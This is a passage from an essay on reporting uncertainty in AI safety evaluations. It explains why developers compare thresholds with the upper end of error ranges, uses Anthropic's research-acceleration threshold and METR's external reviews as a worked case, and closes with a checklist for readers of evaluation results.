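A developer should compare a safety threshold with the more dangerous end of the range. This is the upper end for a dangerous ability and the lower end for a measure of a safeguard, such as the share of attacks that a filter blocks.

Suppose the developer in the cyberattack example requires extra safeguards at a success rate of 78%. The score is 70%, and the sampling interval ends at 76%, so the AI model appears to be below the threshold. The combined range ends at 82%, so the developer can't rule out that the model is above it. Some developers may prefer a one-sided 95% bound, which uses 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96. Here that bound is 80%, also above the threshold. The developer should choose which kind of bound to use before seeing the score.

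Using the upper end of the interval also gives the developer a reason to test well, because a more precise test lowers it. If the safeguards applied only when the lower end passed the threshold, a developer could avoid them by running a small, noisy test. But the cautious rule will also give some safe AI models safeguards they don't need.

A tester who can't produce a combined range can still calculate the smallest omitted error that would change the decision. In the example, the sampling interval ends about 2 points below the threshold, so a bias of just over 2 points would be enough. Gringras found larger shifts from question format alone, so the tester shouldn't say the AI model is safely below 78%.

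Anthropic's own threshold shows why the upper end matters. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

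An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but if it is 2% too low, the true figure is above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

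By November, METR's interval for growth in the index had an upper end of 2.8. The threshold may count only the acceleration that AI causes, which METR guesses is about 80% of the total. Taking 80% of the increase above the old rate lowers the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.7 and the interval to roughly 1.4–2.4, so the upper end is still above 2. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

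### Can judged errors support any conclusion?

Judged components give testers a lot of freedom, because very different values can be presented as expert judgment. In the cyberattack example, a developer who put the set-up and transfer errors at 1 point each would get an upper end of 77% and stay under the 78% threshold. A critic who put the transfer error at 15 points would get a margin of 31 points, wide enough to dismiss almost any score.

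But leaving these errors out treats them as zero, which is also a judgment and usually a worse one. It puts the upper end of the range at 76%, lower than the self-serving developer's. A reviewer can at least compare a stated value of 1 point with published experiments, replace it and recalculate the range.

Testers can limit this freedom by choosing the judged values before they see the score and by publishing the sampling interval separately. They can also check their judgments against outcomes. Pollsters can do this with many past elections, but AI testers have few comparable records, so their judged values will probably be poor at first. Predictions registered before a release, like those of Williams and colleagues, would start to build such records if they included intervals.

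Outside review also helps. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its AI models automating research was very low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's own November judgment is harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in The Indian Express, accepted this but said that the redacted details could help others go faster.

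The objection is a good reason to show every judged value and how it affects the result, but it doesn't justify leaving them out, especially when the sampling interval alone would put an AI model below a safety threshold.

### A checklist for readers

- What is the target quantity, and is the conclusion about the same one?
- How many independent questions or clusters does the result come from?
- Do the error bars show standard errors, 95% intervals or something else, and did the tester allow for the choice of questions or only for repeated runs?
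- Which errors from the set-up, grading, statistical assumptions and transfer to real use are missing, and what are their sizes and directions?
- Has anyone checked the result against human labels, held-out data or real use?
- If there is a combined range, does it allow for shared causes and for biases in a known direction?
- Who chose the judged values, and had they already seen the score?
- Which end of the range is on the dangerous side, and how large an omitted error would move it across the threshold?
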